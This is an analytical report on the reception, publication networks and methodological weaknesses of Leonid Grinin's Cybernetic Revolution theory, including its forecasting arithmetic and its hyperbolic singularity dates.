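# Reception and influence of Leonid Grinin's Cybernetic Revolution theory

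## What the Cybernetic Revolution theory says

Leonid Grinin, a Russian philosopher of history, uses the term "Cybernetic Revolution" for a worldwide change in how people make goods and provide services. He argues that it began in the 1950s and will end in the 2060s or 2070s, by which time systems that need little or no human attention will do much of the work in production, health care and administration. He ranks it with the rise of farming and machine industry, and uses the course of those two revolutions to forecast how this one will end.

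Leonid Grinin, born in 1958 in the Volgograd region, directs the Volgograd Center for Social Research and holds research posts at HSE University in Moscow and the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences. He developed the core of the theory alone and wrote most of its later versions with Anton Grinin of Moscow State University, often with Andrey Korotayev of HSE as a third co-author.

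### Four production principles and three revolutions

The theory is primarily a periodization, a division of history into periods by a stated criterion. In *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History*, Grinin (2007) criticized many such schemes for switching criteria from one period to the next, and he used production throughout. His unit is the production principle, a very long stage in the development of the world's productive forces. It resembles Marx's "mode of production", except that Grinin leaves out property relations and applies it only to the world as a whole, never to a single society. He chose production because a larger surplus and a growing population disrupt the rest of society, because societies can borrow techniques from one another but not natural windfalls or successful wars, and because all of society uses production techniques, while law, politics and religion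 are mostly the work of elites. He does not claim that production always dominates.

In Grinin's theory, each production principle after the hunter-gatherer one begins with a production revolution. To qualify, a change must reach the whole economy, bring into use a new resource that is widespread and hard to exhaust, and raise the productivity of labor or land by orders of magnitude, with a surge in population as one result. Railways and electricity do not meet these criteria, so Grinin treats them as episodes within the industrial principle.

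Each revolution has an initial phase, in which a new kind of production appears in a few places; a modernization phase, in which it spreads and improves; and a final phase, in which a new burst of invention develops it fully. The dates below come from Grinin and Grinin (2014), *The Sixth Kondratieff Wave and the Cybernetic Revolution*.

| Production principle | Span | Initial phase of its revolution | Modernization phase | Final phase |
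|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter-gatherer | about 40,000 to 10,000 years ago | none | none | none |
| Craft-agrarian | 8000 BC to AD 1430 | 8000–5300 BC: hoe farming and herding | 5300–3000 BC: new crops and breeds | 3000–1500 BC: irrigation and the plow |
| Trade-industrial | 1430 to 1955 | 1430–1600: seafaring, water power, division of labor | 1600–1730: wider mechanization, a capitalist economy | 1730–1830: machines and steam |
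| Scientific-cybernetic | 1955 to between 2090 and 2115 | 1955 to 1995 or 2000: automation, electronics, early computing | to the 2030s: personal computers, the internet, mobile phones | 2030s to between 2055 and 2070: self-regulating systems |

These dates are approximate. Elsewhere Grinin starts the Agrarian Revolution 12,000 years ago and the Cybernetic one in 1950, and he calls the chronology simplified and the future phases hypothetical. The industrial row starts before the eighteenth century because Grinin treats the rise of steam and cotton, often taught as the start of the Industrial Revolution, as the final phase of a revolution that began with water mills and ocean-going ships. He notes that the idea of an earlier industrial revolution has wide support among Western historians but few advocates in Russia.

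The revolution takes up only the first half of a production principle. Three more phases follow, which for industry run from 1830 to 1955. The new methods first mature and expand (1830 to 1890), then dominate completely (1890 to 1929), and finally produce elements that do not fit and that prepare the next revolution (1929 to 1955). Production changes most during the revolution itself, while politics, social relations and habits of thought catch up afterwards.

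The theory is too broad to explain much about the history of a single country, and Leonid Grinin concedes that applying it to one takes complicated extra steps. It fits more easily into globalistics, the Russian academic field that studies global processes and problems as a whole, and Big History, the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one continuous process. In *Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend*, Anton Grinin (2016) brings the theory's central idea, self-regulation, into Big History and looks for it at every level of evolution.

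### How the forecast works

Grinin predicts the future by analogy with the past. He holds that each phase has the same role in every revolution and that the phases keep roughly the same proportions in length, so the Agrarian and Industrial Revolutions serve as a template for the unfinished Cybernetic Revolution. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Historical Process* (Grinin and Grinin 2015) describes these roles in some detail.

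In an initial phase, technologies that used to be optional join into a system. Factories of the early twentieth century already had automatic devices, for instance to prevent electrical accidents, but industry could have managed without them, and the assembly line mattered far more. After 1950 automation became essential, and together with electronics, synthetic materials, nuclear power and space technology it began a new kind of production. Fusion power then fell short of expectations and deep-sea exploration stayed exotic, while information technology took the lead.

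A modernization phase is slower in that fewer inventions are fundamentally new, although they spread fast. Eventually the spread reaches saturation, and the components of the next system are all present except a decisive one. The missing component may be political as well as technical. Grinin and Grinin expect deep changes in the world order during this phase and cite as precedents the Peace of Westphalia and the revolutions in England, the Netherlands, America and France. These precedents fit loosely, since Grinin and Grinin's own table dates the end of the industrial modernization phase to 1730, decades before the American and French revolutions.

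Grinin and Grinin argue that the final phase starts when the decisive component emerges, and that it emerges outside the leading sector. Wool was the great industry of early industrial Europe, but the machine age began in cotton, a smaller trade where spinning and weaving ran at mismatched speeds. The search for a solution to this narrow problem brought in steam engines, coal and mechanical devices that inventors had already produced. They conclude that information technology, the leading sector of the present phase, will not lead the next one. They expect the next qualitative breakthrough in computing around the 2050s and think it will include machines that largely replace human programmers.

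The expected start date of the final phase has shifted slightly. In 2015 Grinin and Grinin thought the modernization phase was about half over and expected the final phase to begin in the 2030s or 2040s. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *Does Covid-19 Accelerate the Cybernetic Revolution?*, narrowed this to the 2030s, arguing that the pandemic had pushed demand toward medicine, biotechnology and digital control. Grinin and Grinin (2023), in *Technologies*, wrote that the modernization phase had finished. But Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024), in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that the world was still at the end of that phase, and took the slow progress of driverless cars and the internet of things as signs that the older wave of technology was running out.

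### Why medicine comes first

If the breakthrough comes from outside the leading sector, forecasting it requires a way to identify which sector it will come from. Grinin and Grinin derive requirements for that sector from the cases of grain and cotton. It must make something people cannot do without, address a pressing problem in its society, and be able to spur development in many other branches. It should also have weak resistance to new techniques, high profits, steady demand, and a lot of room for productivity growth.

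They then test candidate fields against these requirements. They reject green energy because they expect it only to coexist with older sources, as hydroelectric and nuclear power do. Robotics comes closer. They write that it could have been the breakthrough field if robots able to do varied service work had existed, but they judged the investment and technical progress of the time, including work on neural networks, too weak. In their view, only medicine met every requirement. People are always ready to pay for health, new treatments face few cultural or social barriers, and a hospital can use robots, new materials, gene engineering and computing all at once. The decisive invention might be a successful way to fight cancer. The requirements are less selective than they look, though, because many industries have high profits, steady demand and room to grow. The case against robotics also rested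 on the state of the field in about 2015.

Population aging is a stronger reason for the theory's focus on medicine. As the number of old people grows, countries run short of workers and pension bills rise, and both pressures create demand for treatments that keep people healthy and working longer. Grinin and colleagues also expect the growing middle class in developing countries to spend more on health as it becomes richer and better educated. Leonid Grinin, Anton Grinin and Korotayev give the theory its fullest recent statement in *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging* (2024). The historian Andrea Komlosy, who reviewed the book, reports in *What Could Happen in the Next One Hundred Years?* (2025) its forecast that by 2050 people over 65 will be more than twice as numerous as children under five. She also notes that the three expect aging to speed up technological development for some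 decades and later slow it down, because an older population will care less for constant novelty and consumption. Grinin et al. call the resulting society, which will be elderly and rely almost entirely on smart technologies, "Cybernetic W-society".

Grinin expects medical needs to link a larger group of technologies, which he calls MANBRIC: medical, additive (3D printing), nano-, bio-, robotic, information and cognitive technologies. The name expands an older acronym, NBIC, which other writers use for the convergence of nano-, bio-, information and cognitive technologies. In 2014 the Grinins still wrote MBNRIC, without the additive part. They predict a merger of the seven fields more than a separate boom in each. They think the general direction is toward correcting and even modifying the human body: replacement organs grown or manufactured to order, less invasive surgery, some changes to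 the genome, and longer life as a mass-market service. They expect two or three decades between the first steps and common use.

Grinin ties this timetable to Kondratieff waves, proposed economic cycles of about 40 to 60 years that many long-run economists link to new technologies. Grinin and Grinin date the present wave, the sixth, from around 2020 to the 2060s or 2070s, so that it merges with the final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution from the 2030s or 2040s. The upswing of the fourth wave, from 1947 to the early 1970s, coincided with the revolution's initial phase, which they say explains why the world economy grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than in the upswings of the third and fifth waves. The fifth wave lacked this boost because it fell mostly in the modernization phase. They expect an upswing that coincides with the final phase to be strong, as the fourth wave's was.

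### Self-regulating systems, self-managing systems and AI

In 2007 Grinin called the third upheaval the Information-Scientific Revolution, and the label "Cybernetic Revolution" appeared in the 2010s. Much of the forecast was already in place under the earlier name, including a second burst of invention in the 2030s or 2040s, possibly starting with changes to human biology, and a vast growth in the power to direct natural and industrial processes. *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems* (Grinin and Grinin 2016) explains the new name. Cybernetics is the science of information and control in complex systems, and they regard control as the link between the computers of the 1950s and the medicine of the 2040s, whereas "information" would describe only the part of the revolution that has already happened.

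Grinin and Grinin define a self-regulating system as one that responds to feedback from its surroundings and works with little or no human intervention. Their examples include satellites, pilotless planes, artificial hearts, medical ventilators and programs that trade shares. Most existing systems are machines or software, but Grinin and Grinin expect many more in biology, farming, medicine, the environment and government in the final phase. In government, Grinin and colleagues foresee "socio-technical" systems that use AI to regulate how people deal with officials and with one another.

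Self-managing systems are the most advanced of the self-regulating ones. Grinin and his co-authors borrowed the term from computer science, where it describes systems that cut running costs by looking after themselves, and they use it loosely for systems that make complex decisions on their own. A car navigator, one of the Grinins' everyday examples, is self-regulating because it lays out and adjusts a route without help, but the driver still chooses the destination and steers. The medical environment that the 2024 book describes would do more on its own. It would continuously scan a person's organs, notice a dangerous change, decide how to respond, and then give an injection or call an emergency team. The boundary is not strict, and the later writings often combine the two terms as "self-regulating/managing".

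Neither term means the same as AI. To explain the difference, the 2024 book relies on a definition from the early 1980s by the computer scientists Avron Barr and Edward Feigenbaum, for whom AI is the part of computer science that designs intelligent computer systems. Grinin and his co-authors like this definition because it separates the technology from the systems that use it. They compare AI to the engine in a car or a tractor. Nearly every self-managing system will contain AI, but AI does not determine what the system is for or how all such systems work, since some are physiological or genetic. In the second article of the same study, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) add that AI will always remain a tool and never become an independent actor. On this view, a great advance in AI alone would not complete the Cybernetic Revolution, which also requires self-regulation to spread into living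 bodies, farms and public administration.

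## Who publishes, cites and uses the theory

Much of the writing on the Cybernetic Revolution has appeared in journals Leonid Grinin helps edit or in books from a publishing house he directs. The theory has also appeared elsewhere, in three papers in an international forecasting journal and several Springer books. The clearest example of an outside scholar using it is a 2022 book by Andrea Komlosy, a University of Vienna historian who later reviewed the 2024 book by the Grinins and Korotayev.

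### The journals and their publisher

Grinin has a senior post at three academic journals: *Social Evolution & History*, the *Journal of Globalization Studies* and *Vek globalizatsii* ("Age of Globalization"). Uchitel, a firm in Volgograd, publishes all three.

| Journal | Founded | Issues a year | Grinin's position | Other senior editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Social Evolution & History* | 2002 | 2 | editor | Dmitri Bondarenko, Andrey Korotayev |
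| *Age of Globalization* | 2008 | 4 | *shef-redaktor* | Alexander Chumakov, *glavny redaktor* |
| *Journal of Globalization Studies* | 2010 | 2 | editor | Andrey Korotayev, Victor de Munck, James Sheffield |

Sources give Grinin different titles at *Age of Globalization*. Uchitel's *Contributors to the issue*, a set of author biographies, lists him as editor-in-chief. The masthead of the journal's first issue of 2025 lists him as *shef-redaktor* and Chumakov, a philosopher at Moscow State University, as *glavny redaktor*, the usual Russian term for an editor-in-chief. The journal's English page has the plural heading "Editors-in-Chief", so the two men probably share the top position. Chumakov seems to handle the daily work, since the editorial office is in his faculty and the contact address is his.

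Grinin also co-edits two yearbooks, *Evolution* and *History & Mathematics*, and is deputy editor of three more Russian journals, on philosophy, modern history and historical psychology. Uchitel lists all three among its academic titles. The firm, which says it was founded in 1989, mainly sells teaching materials, with more than 40 new books a month for schools and kindergartens.

A short author biography on Google Play names Grinin as the director of Uchitel. Another, reproduced on the P2P Foundation's wiki, adds that he founded the firm after starting out teaching in rural schools. Neither is a strong source, but *Social Evolution & History*'s *Information for contributors* also gives Uchitel as his affiliation. That page, apparently an old one, instructs authors to send the paper copy of a manuscript to Grinin alone. He can therefore be the author, editor and publisher of the same article.

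The journals do have safeguards. Under the rules of *Social Evolution & History*, editorial staff read every submission and send the promising ones to referees, who normally stay anonymous, before a senior editor decides. An editor who has a collaborative tie to an author should hand the manuscript to a colleague. Grinin and Korotayev are two of the three editors, so an article they wrote together could go to the third, Bondarenko, or to a member of the editorial board. The board and council include well-known scholars from outside Russia, such as the sociologists Randall Collins and Michael Mann and the Big History author Fred Spier. Their membership adds to the journal's standing but does not mean that they agree with Grinin's theory.

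The founding English article, *Production Revolutions and Periodization of History*, came out in *Social Evolution & History* in 2007. A year earlier, Grinin had published "Periodization of History: A Theoretic-Mathematical Analysis" in the yearbook *History & Mathematics*. The pattern recurs in later work:

- In 2015 Uchitel published *From Chipper to Nanorobots*, a Russian monograph that Anton Grinin co-wrote, as an author's note from Uchitel records. Its subtitle announces a coming age of self-regulating systems. In 2016 it published the Grinins' English monograph *The Cybernetic Revolution and the Forthcoming Epoch of Self-Regulating Systems*.
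- In 2020 a paper on the long-term growth of technology appeared in a forecasting journal, and a chapter on the rate of technological growth appeared in a Springer volume.
- In 2022 the Grinins and Korotayev published two English papers arguing that Covid had accelerated the Cybernetic Revolution.

Similar titles do not prove that the texts are the same, and scholars often translate an article or expand it into a chapter. Under the journals' rules, authors should not publish essentially the same research in more than one journal. Someone would have to compare the texts to determine whether any of these pairs breaks that rule. Grinin's bibliography lists more than 500 publications, but because of the overlap, that number is a poor measure of how much separate work supports the theory.

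### Globalistics, Big History and futures studies

In Russia, the theory's institutional home is the field of globalistics. The Faculty of Global Studies at Moscow State University houses the office of *Age of Globalization* and is associated with the *Journal of Globalization Studies*. In 2023 Anton and Leonid Grinin contributed the chapter *Technologies* to a report to the Russian Association of the Club of Rome. The Club, an international group, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which forecast how population and industry would run up against finite resources. The chapter presents the theory to readers interested in policy, but its inclusion does not mean that the Club endorses the theory.

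Globalistics is much wider than Grinin's theory. The articles in the 2025 issue of *Age of Globalization* cover subjects such as the BRICS countries, the regulation of cryptocurrency and Buddhist attitudes to ecology, and none has the Cybernetic Revolution in its title. The field has also lost ground in Russian philosophy. According to the introduction to a set of interviews by Chumakov in the same issue, recent philosophical events in Russia have almost ignored global problems, and hardly anyone now defends a dissertation on them. The introduction also says that Russian philosophers have limited opportunities to attend conferences abroad and had only a token presence at the 2024 World Congress of Philosophy in Rome. If this is right, a strong position in globalistics brings the theory fewer new readers than it once would have.

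Big History has given Grinin more contact with foreign scholars. He is deputy director of the Eurasian Center for Big History and System Forecasting, part of the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences. *Teaching & Researching Big History* (Grinin, Baker et al., 2014) collects work from the first conference of the International Big History Association. Two of its four editors, David Baker and Esther Quaedackers, came from outside the Russian group, but Uchitel published it.

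Later volumes came from Springer, a large commercial academic publisher. *The 21st Century Singularity and Global Futures* (2020) contains the chapter on technological growth. *Navigating Complexity in Big History* (2025) and *Complexity in Universal Evolution* (2026) concern the growth of complexity across cosmic, biological and human history. Periodization is still a main theme, and Korotayev's work in the 2026 volume includes a chapter on dividing biological and social history into periods. Big History thus gives Grinin's periodization a wider use, but its readers need not accept his forecast about medicine and self-regulating systems.

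In futures studies, the main outlet is *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, an Elsevier journal with no tie to Uchitel. The Grinins and Korotayev published three papers there:

- "Forthcoming Kondratieff Wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and Global Ageing" (2017) linked the theory to long economic cycles and to population aging, the pairing that later became the subject of their 2024 book.
- "A Quantitative Analysis of Worldwide Long-Term Technology Growth" (2020) took the analysis from 40,000 BC to the early twenty-second century.
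- "COVID-19 Pandemic as a Trigger for the Acceleration of the Cybernetic Revolution" (2022) extended the argument to government and social relations.

These three papers are better evidence of outside acceptance than anything in the Uchitel journals, because they appeared in an established journal where Grinin's circle did not control the decision to publish. But the theory's advocates wrote all three, so the papers do not show that other forecasters have adopted it.

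Grinin is also known among researchers who study long economic cycles. The International N. D. Kondratieff Foundation gave him its gold medal in 2012, and that year he co-edited a volume on Kondratieff waves with Korotayev and the Portuguese scholar Tessaleno Devezas. But Russian economists have a rival theory of technological modes, which Dmitry Lvov and Sergei Glazyev developed in the 1980s. It divides industrial history into clusters of linked technologies, each lasting about as long as a Kondratieff wave. An economist can use it to forecast the next wave of technology without accepting Grinin's much longer production principles.

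### Andrea Komlosy and the Covid lockdowns

The following examples show how scholars outside Grinin's group have used the theory. Measuring how often they have used it would require citation counts for the main works and a sample of the papers that cite them, and this report includes neither.

Komlosy (2022) used the theory to interpret the Covid lockdowns. Promedia in Vienna published the work as *Zeitenwende. Corona, Big Data und die kybernetische Zukunft* ("Turn of an Era: Corona ..."). The book opens with three kinds of cycle: business cycles, cycles in which one great power replaces another, and "evolutionary" cycles that separate ages of human history. In *Re-examining the Concept of Secular Transformation*, Komlosy (2024) credits the Grinins and Korotayev with this model.

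Komlosy argues that the pandemic arrived when three cycles were turning. A long economic wave was in its depression phase, power was moving from the United States toward Asia and the Pacific, and the industrial production principle was giving way to the cybernetic one. She says the response to Covid then sped up all three changes. Closures pushed work, teaching and shopping online. Governments subsidized tests and vaccines and in some cases made them compulsory, while tracking apps and body monitoring accustomed people to digital control. In her view, the industries that gained were those Grinin groups under MANBRIC technologies.

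She also changes the theory considerably. The Grinins and Korotayev avoid the word "capitalism", as Komlosy points out in her review of their book, but she writes about what she calls cybernetic capitalism. Companies in this system extract data from human activity much as older industries extracted raw materials. She argues that "users" of digital services are really "givers", because with every click they hand over knowledge about their habits, contacts and wishes. Here she draws more on Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, than on Grinin.

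Grinin's theory is useful to Komlosy in a dispute on the political left about whether capitalism will end. She describes several schools that expect it to. Some think financial speculation will deprive production of investment, and others think digital monopolies are turning the system into a new feudalism. The sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein held that capitalism could no longer recover from its crises. Komlosy replies that these writers underestimate how well capitalism renews itself through new industries and technologies. She can draw on Grinin's theory to explain where the renewal might come from, because it predicts a new production principle, with medicine and biotechnology as leading sectors.

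Komlosy's method also differs from Grinin's. He infers the course of the present revolution from the phases of two earlier ones, while she treats the years 2020 to 2022 as a natural experiment and looks for signs of the new order in what governments and companies did. Her work gives the theory some of the detailed recent evidence that its long time scale leaves out. It is weaker as an independent test because she began with the theory's categories, which made her likely to find the medical and digital industries at the center of events. She also writes that Grinin and Korotayev took her observations into account when they reached a similar conclusion about Covid in 2022, so their agreement with her is partly the result of an exchange between them.

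Komlosy makes a claim about the pandemic in her review of the 2024 book that conflicts with the evidence. She writes that governments, health organizations and media "constructed a health crisis" out of a curable disease with a low risk of death. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic. The estimate compares deaths from all causes with the number expected from earlier years, so it does not depend on how doctors tested for the virus or recorded causes of death. It includes indirect deaths, such as those of patients whom full hospitals could not treat, but a toll that large is still incompatible with a crisis that officials and journalists made up.

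The argument about leading industries does not depend on this claim. Lockdowns increased demand for digital services, and governments bought huge quantities of vaccines, whether or not the measures were justified. The Grinins and Korotayev's argument that Covid accelerated the revolution also depends only on the shift in demand.

Komlosy has brought the theory's vocabulary into German. She wrote in 2024 that German-speaking global studies had not yet taken up the Russian school. She presented her book across Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Her article *Ein Schub für den Überwachungskapitalismus* ("A Boost for Surveillance Capitalism") introduced the "MANBRIC complex" to readers of an Austrian trade union publisher, and lists artificial body parts, vaccines and surveillance devices among the complex's products.

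Other German-language scholars have responded to Komlosy's book. Hein (2024) reviewed it over four pages in *PERIPHERIE*, a German journal of politics, economics and culture. Kerstin Störl commented on it in about 25 pages of a volume on social transformation from the Leibniz-Sozietät (2026), a learned society in Berlin. In the United States, the sociologist Chase-Dunn (2023) announced the book on a mailing list for researchers on the world economy. He sits on the editorial council of *Social Evolution & History*, so he was already connected with Grinin's circle. The responses by Hein and Störl are better evidence of interest from outside that circle, but they were responses to Komlosy's book, and their readers met Grinin's ideas at second hand.

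### The two reviews of the 2024 book

*Social Evolution & History* published the two long reviews of *Cybernetic Revolution and Global Aging*. Komlosy's came out in March 2025, and Antony Harper's *The Cybernetic Revolution* (2026) followed a year later. Harper, of Benedictine University in Illinois, calls his text a "book condensation". He goes through the book chapter by chapter and praises its authors' insight. Both reviews exceed the journal's 2,500-word limit for review articles.

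Two of the journal's three editors, Grinin and Korotayev, wrote the book under review. The conflict-of-interest rule would require both to stand aside and leave the decision to Bondarenko or a board member. Even if they did, the reviews don't show that an independent journal thought the book important enough to discuss. Komlosy was not a detached reviewer either, because her own book relies on the theory, as she tells her readers.

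The reviews may still be honest and their arguments sound. Komlosy states serious reservations about the forecast and the authors' faith in technology, and the journal printed them.

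## Objections to its periods and its forecasting method

Grinin's forecast depends on an argument with four steps:

1. Changes in production technology mark the main stages of history.
2. Each stage, or production principle, passes through six phases.
3. A given phase takes up a similar share of every stage, although each stage is much shorter than the one before.
4. Anyone who knows how long the first phase of the present stage lasted can therefore date the later ones.

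Few scholars have criticized the theory by name in English. The main ones are Komlosy and Harper, who reviewed the 2024 book, and neither tests the arithmetic. It is unclear how much criticism exists in Russian. Other researchers have criticized the wider practice of fitting curves to long lists of historical milestones. Grinin's published tables also allow some simple checks.

### Production as the criterion

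In 2007 Grinin conceded that every periodization is one-sided and simplifies history. He argued that a scholar can reduce the distortion by using one criterion throughout. He also warned that figures and diagrams "cannot prove too much by themselves", especially for ancient periods with unreliable dates. In his view, a theory this broad has to explain the facts better than its rivals.

However, Grinin does not keep to one criterion himself. His hunter-gatherer phases follow the climate. The third covers the greatest spread of the glaciers, and the fifth covers the warming after it. The second agrarian phase ends with the unification of Egypt, and the fourth ends with the rise of vast empires from Rome to China. The fifth industrial phase ends with the economic crisis of 1929. Grinin defends the climate dates by arguing that nature was part of the productive forces when people had few tools.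 That is reasonable for the Stone Age, but it does not explain why political and financial events mark later boundaries.

The Russian historian Pavel Miliukov and the Russian social theorist A. S. Khotsei rejected the idea of a single history of humankind and held that only particular societies have histories, though neither was writing about Grinin's periods. Grinin replies that globalization is turning humankind into a real system, and that researchers already study world population as a whole. This reply is convincing for recent centuries but weaker for 20,000 years ago, when a new stone tool in France made no difference to most people alive.

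### Six phases with similar shares

Grinin wrote in 2007 that a production principle could also have two or three phases, but that he found six more convenient. The number of phases affects the later mathematics, which depends on counting the boundaries between them.

Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, give the fullest account of the procedure. They divide the length of each phase by the length of its production principle. The first phase takes up 33.3 percent of the hunter-gatherer principle, 28.7 percent of the agrarian one and 32.4 percent of the industrial one. They also compare neighboring phases and groups of phases, and conclude that the consistency "cannot be accidental". They then estimate that the six cybernetic phases will last 40, 35, 25, 15, 10 and 10 years, but publish no formula for deriving these estimates from the shares.

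Some of the ratios between phase lengths vary widely. The third phase was 1.67 times as long as the fourth in the hunter-gatherer and industrial principles, but only 1.15 times as long in the agrarian one. The fifth phase was at least 1.5 times as long as the sixth in all three, yet the forecast gives them equal lengths. The published averages also include the forecast row, so using them to support the forecast is partly circular.

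A simpler explanation for the remaining similarity is that Grinin expected history to accelerate, which may have influenced where he put uncertain boundaries. If a historian divides any period into six phases whose lengths shrink in the proportions 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the phases take up 29, 24, 19, 14, 10 and 5 percent of the whole. The agrarian shares are similar, at 29, 25, 16, 14, 11 and 6 percent.

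The start of farming shows how much freedom Grinin had in choosing his dates. He and his colleagues report that scholars often place it between 12,000 and 9,000 years ago, and they choose an intermediate figure of 10,000. If the other dates stayed the same, a start 12,000 years ago would raise the first phase's share of the agrarian principle to 41 percent, and a start 9,000 years ago would lower it to 20 percent. If the first phase of the cybernetic principle lasted 40 years and took up the same share, the principle would end in about 2052 with the earlier start of farming and in about 2153 with the later one.

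### Dating the phases still to come

The industrial principle has the best-documented dates: 1430, 1600, 1730, 1830, 1890, 1929 and 1955. Its phases lasted 170, 130, 100, 60, 39 and 26 years, and the first took up 32.4 percent of the 525-year total. If the first phase of the cybernetic principle lasted 40 years, from 1955 to 1995, dividing 40 by 0.324 gives a total of about 123 years for the whole principle and an end date of about 2078. If the first phase ended in 2000, the total is about 139 years and the end date about 2094.

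Grinin has used both 1995 and 2000 for the end of the first phase. No historian could settle a difference of five years, yet it moves the end of the period by about sixteen years and the start of the revolution's final phase by about nine. The table compares these results with the published forecasts.

| Forecast | Final phase of the revolution begins | Final phase ends | Production principle ends |
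|---|---|---|---|
| Grinin, 2007 | 2030–2040 | 2055–2070 | 2090–2115 |
| The Grinins, 2014–2015 | 2030s or 2040s | 2055–2070 | 2090–2115 |
| Grinin and colleagues, 2022 | 2030 | 2055 | 2090 |
| 2024 book, as its reviewers report it | 2030s | 2060s–2070s | 2090s or early 22nd century |
| Industrial shares, first phase to 1995 | 2026 | 2049 | 2078 |
| Industrial shares, first phase to 2000 | 2034 | 2061 | 2094 |

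Grinin's published dates have hardly moved in 17 years. This makes the forecast easier to test, since he has not pushed the final phase back as it came closer. But the stability is not evidence that the forecast is right, because the dates come mostly from the lengths of much earlier phases and new inventions have little effect on them. The first real test will come in the 2030s, and the result may be hard to judge because Grinin has not said what would count as the absence of a medical breakthrough.

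Grinin rightly warns that the future phases are hypothetical. His method is based on only three earlier cases, two of which rely on rounded prehistoric or ancient dates.

### Hyperbolic growth and the year 2106

Grinin and his co-authors also use the phases to measure the speed of technological progress. In *A quantitative analysis of worldwide long-term technology growth* (2020), Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev gave 2106 as a possible date for a technological singularity.

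The calculation uses hyperbolic growth, which follows the formula x = C/(T − t), where x is the growing quantity, t is the date, C is a constant, and T is the date at which x becomes infinite. The quantity doubles each time the number of years left until T halves, whereas exponential growth doubles at equal intervals. If T is 2106, 676 years remained in 1430, so x doubled by 1768, again by 1937 and again by about 2021.

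For x, the three authors use the number of phase boundaries per year, which is one divided by the length of a phase. The first hunter-gatherer phase lasted 10,000 years, so its rate is 0.0001, and the last industrial phase lasted 26 years, so its rate is 0.038. In the expanded 2022 version of the article, they first fitted the curve to the 19 completed phases, and the formula became infinite in 2018. They reached their date of 2106 by adding four phases that the theory forecasts, up to 2080.

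The later date therefore depends on the theory, so it is not independent evidence for it. Grinin and colleagues acknowledge that the date holds only if their forecast of the phases is right. They present the 2018 result as a check on their mathematics, because it is close to the dates other researchers have found, and they take the absence of any explosion in 2018 as a sign that progress had already slowed.

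Both curves have an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the rates in the second series vary a thousandfold, and a close overall fit across such a range can hide large errors. For 1929 to 1955, the second formula gives a rate of about 0.02, roughly half the figure in the authors' table.

More seriously, the measure is based only on how close together Grinin placed his boundaries, not on any record of inventions. By this measure, progress slowed from 0.038 to 0.025 when the Cybernetic Revolution began, because a 40-year phase followed a 26-year one. It also slowed when farming began. Yet Grinin and colleagues describe the first phase of a production principle as a time when innovations explode.

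They treat 2106 as an "inflection zone" before which growth must leave the hyperbolic path, not as a date when progress will become infinitely fast. They say progress has been slow since the 1990s, will speed up from the 2030s or early 2040s, and will slow again around the end of the century as the population ages. In 2007 Grinin was less sure that conservatism could hold technology back. The researcher Sergey Tsirel had suggested that people's attachment to the habits of their youth slows historical change, but Grinin doubted that this effect would be strong enough.

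Grinin had by then answered a related objection from the historian Igor Diakonoff, who divided history into eight phases. Diakonoff wrote that infinity makes no sense in history, since changes cannot come every day or every second. Grinin replied that his curve shows only technology, and that society as a whole cannot change faster than its slowest parts, such as religion and morals, which need new generations to change. This answers the objection about infinity but gives no date for the slowdown.

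### Other singularity dates

The best-known date of this kind comes from the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who in 1960 fitted a hyperbola to world population from AD 1 to 1958. Their formula gave an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Population growth began to slow in the 1960s, so a curve that had matched nearly two thousand years of estimates failed within about a decade of its publication.

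Other researchers have fitted curves to lists of milestones. The physicist Theodore Modis and the futurist Ray Kurzweil compiled a list that runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled one that starts with the origin of life. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalyzed such lists and dated the singularity to 2029 from the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2027 from Panov's. He concluded, against Kurzweil, that change will more likely slow down after the singularity.

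Grinin and colleagues think the similar dates support their pattern. But they note that seven of Panov's eight milestones since 40,000 years ago involve major technological breakthroughs. Several match Grinin's boundaries, including the beginning of farming, the first industrial revolution around 1500 and the information revolution of 1950. Because the two lists partly share the same data, their agreement only weakly confirms the pattern.

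The strongest criticism of these dates comes from three physicists, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, whose *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2025) presents models in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. These models reproduce the hyperbolic curves, but the singularity appears only when time is continuous. If time advances in steps, each step adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite at every date. For the Modis–Kurzweil list, their continuous model becomes infinite in about 2058. Their step-by-step version predicts one milestone around 2045 and another around 2065, passing the supposed singularity without a break. The physicists call the 2065 date purely speculative.

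They also found that the predicted date of the singularity depends heavily on where the data stop. Von Foerster had already noticed that the singularity would have been about 300 years away with the data available to Charlemagne, and about 30 years away with the data available to Napoleon. The refits by Bellina and colleagues differ from the earlier results by up to 58 years.

| Data | Earlier date | Refit by Bellina and colleagues |
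|---|---|---|
| World population | 2026 | 2084 |
| Panov's milestones | 2027 | 2016 |
| Modis–Kurzweil milestones | 2029 | 2058 |
| Grinin's phases, completed only | 2018 | none |
| Grinin's phases, with four forecast ones | 2106 | none |

The objection about continuous time only slightly weakens Grinin's theory, because he never expected infinite growth. Bellina and colleagues raise a more serious objection, directed partly at Korotayev's work. They argue that nobody can infer a coming slowdown from the fitted date, because the formula contains no limits on growth, such as scarce resources. If they are right, the 2106 date is not evidence of when technology will slow down, and Grinin's prediction of a slowdown depends entirely on his separate argument about aging.

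They also examined US patents, which are a more direct, though imperfect, record of invention. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, with no singularity. A different measure of technology can therefore give a different curve for the period that matters most to the forecast, although this does not refute a hyperbolic pattern over 40,000 years.

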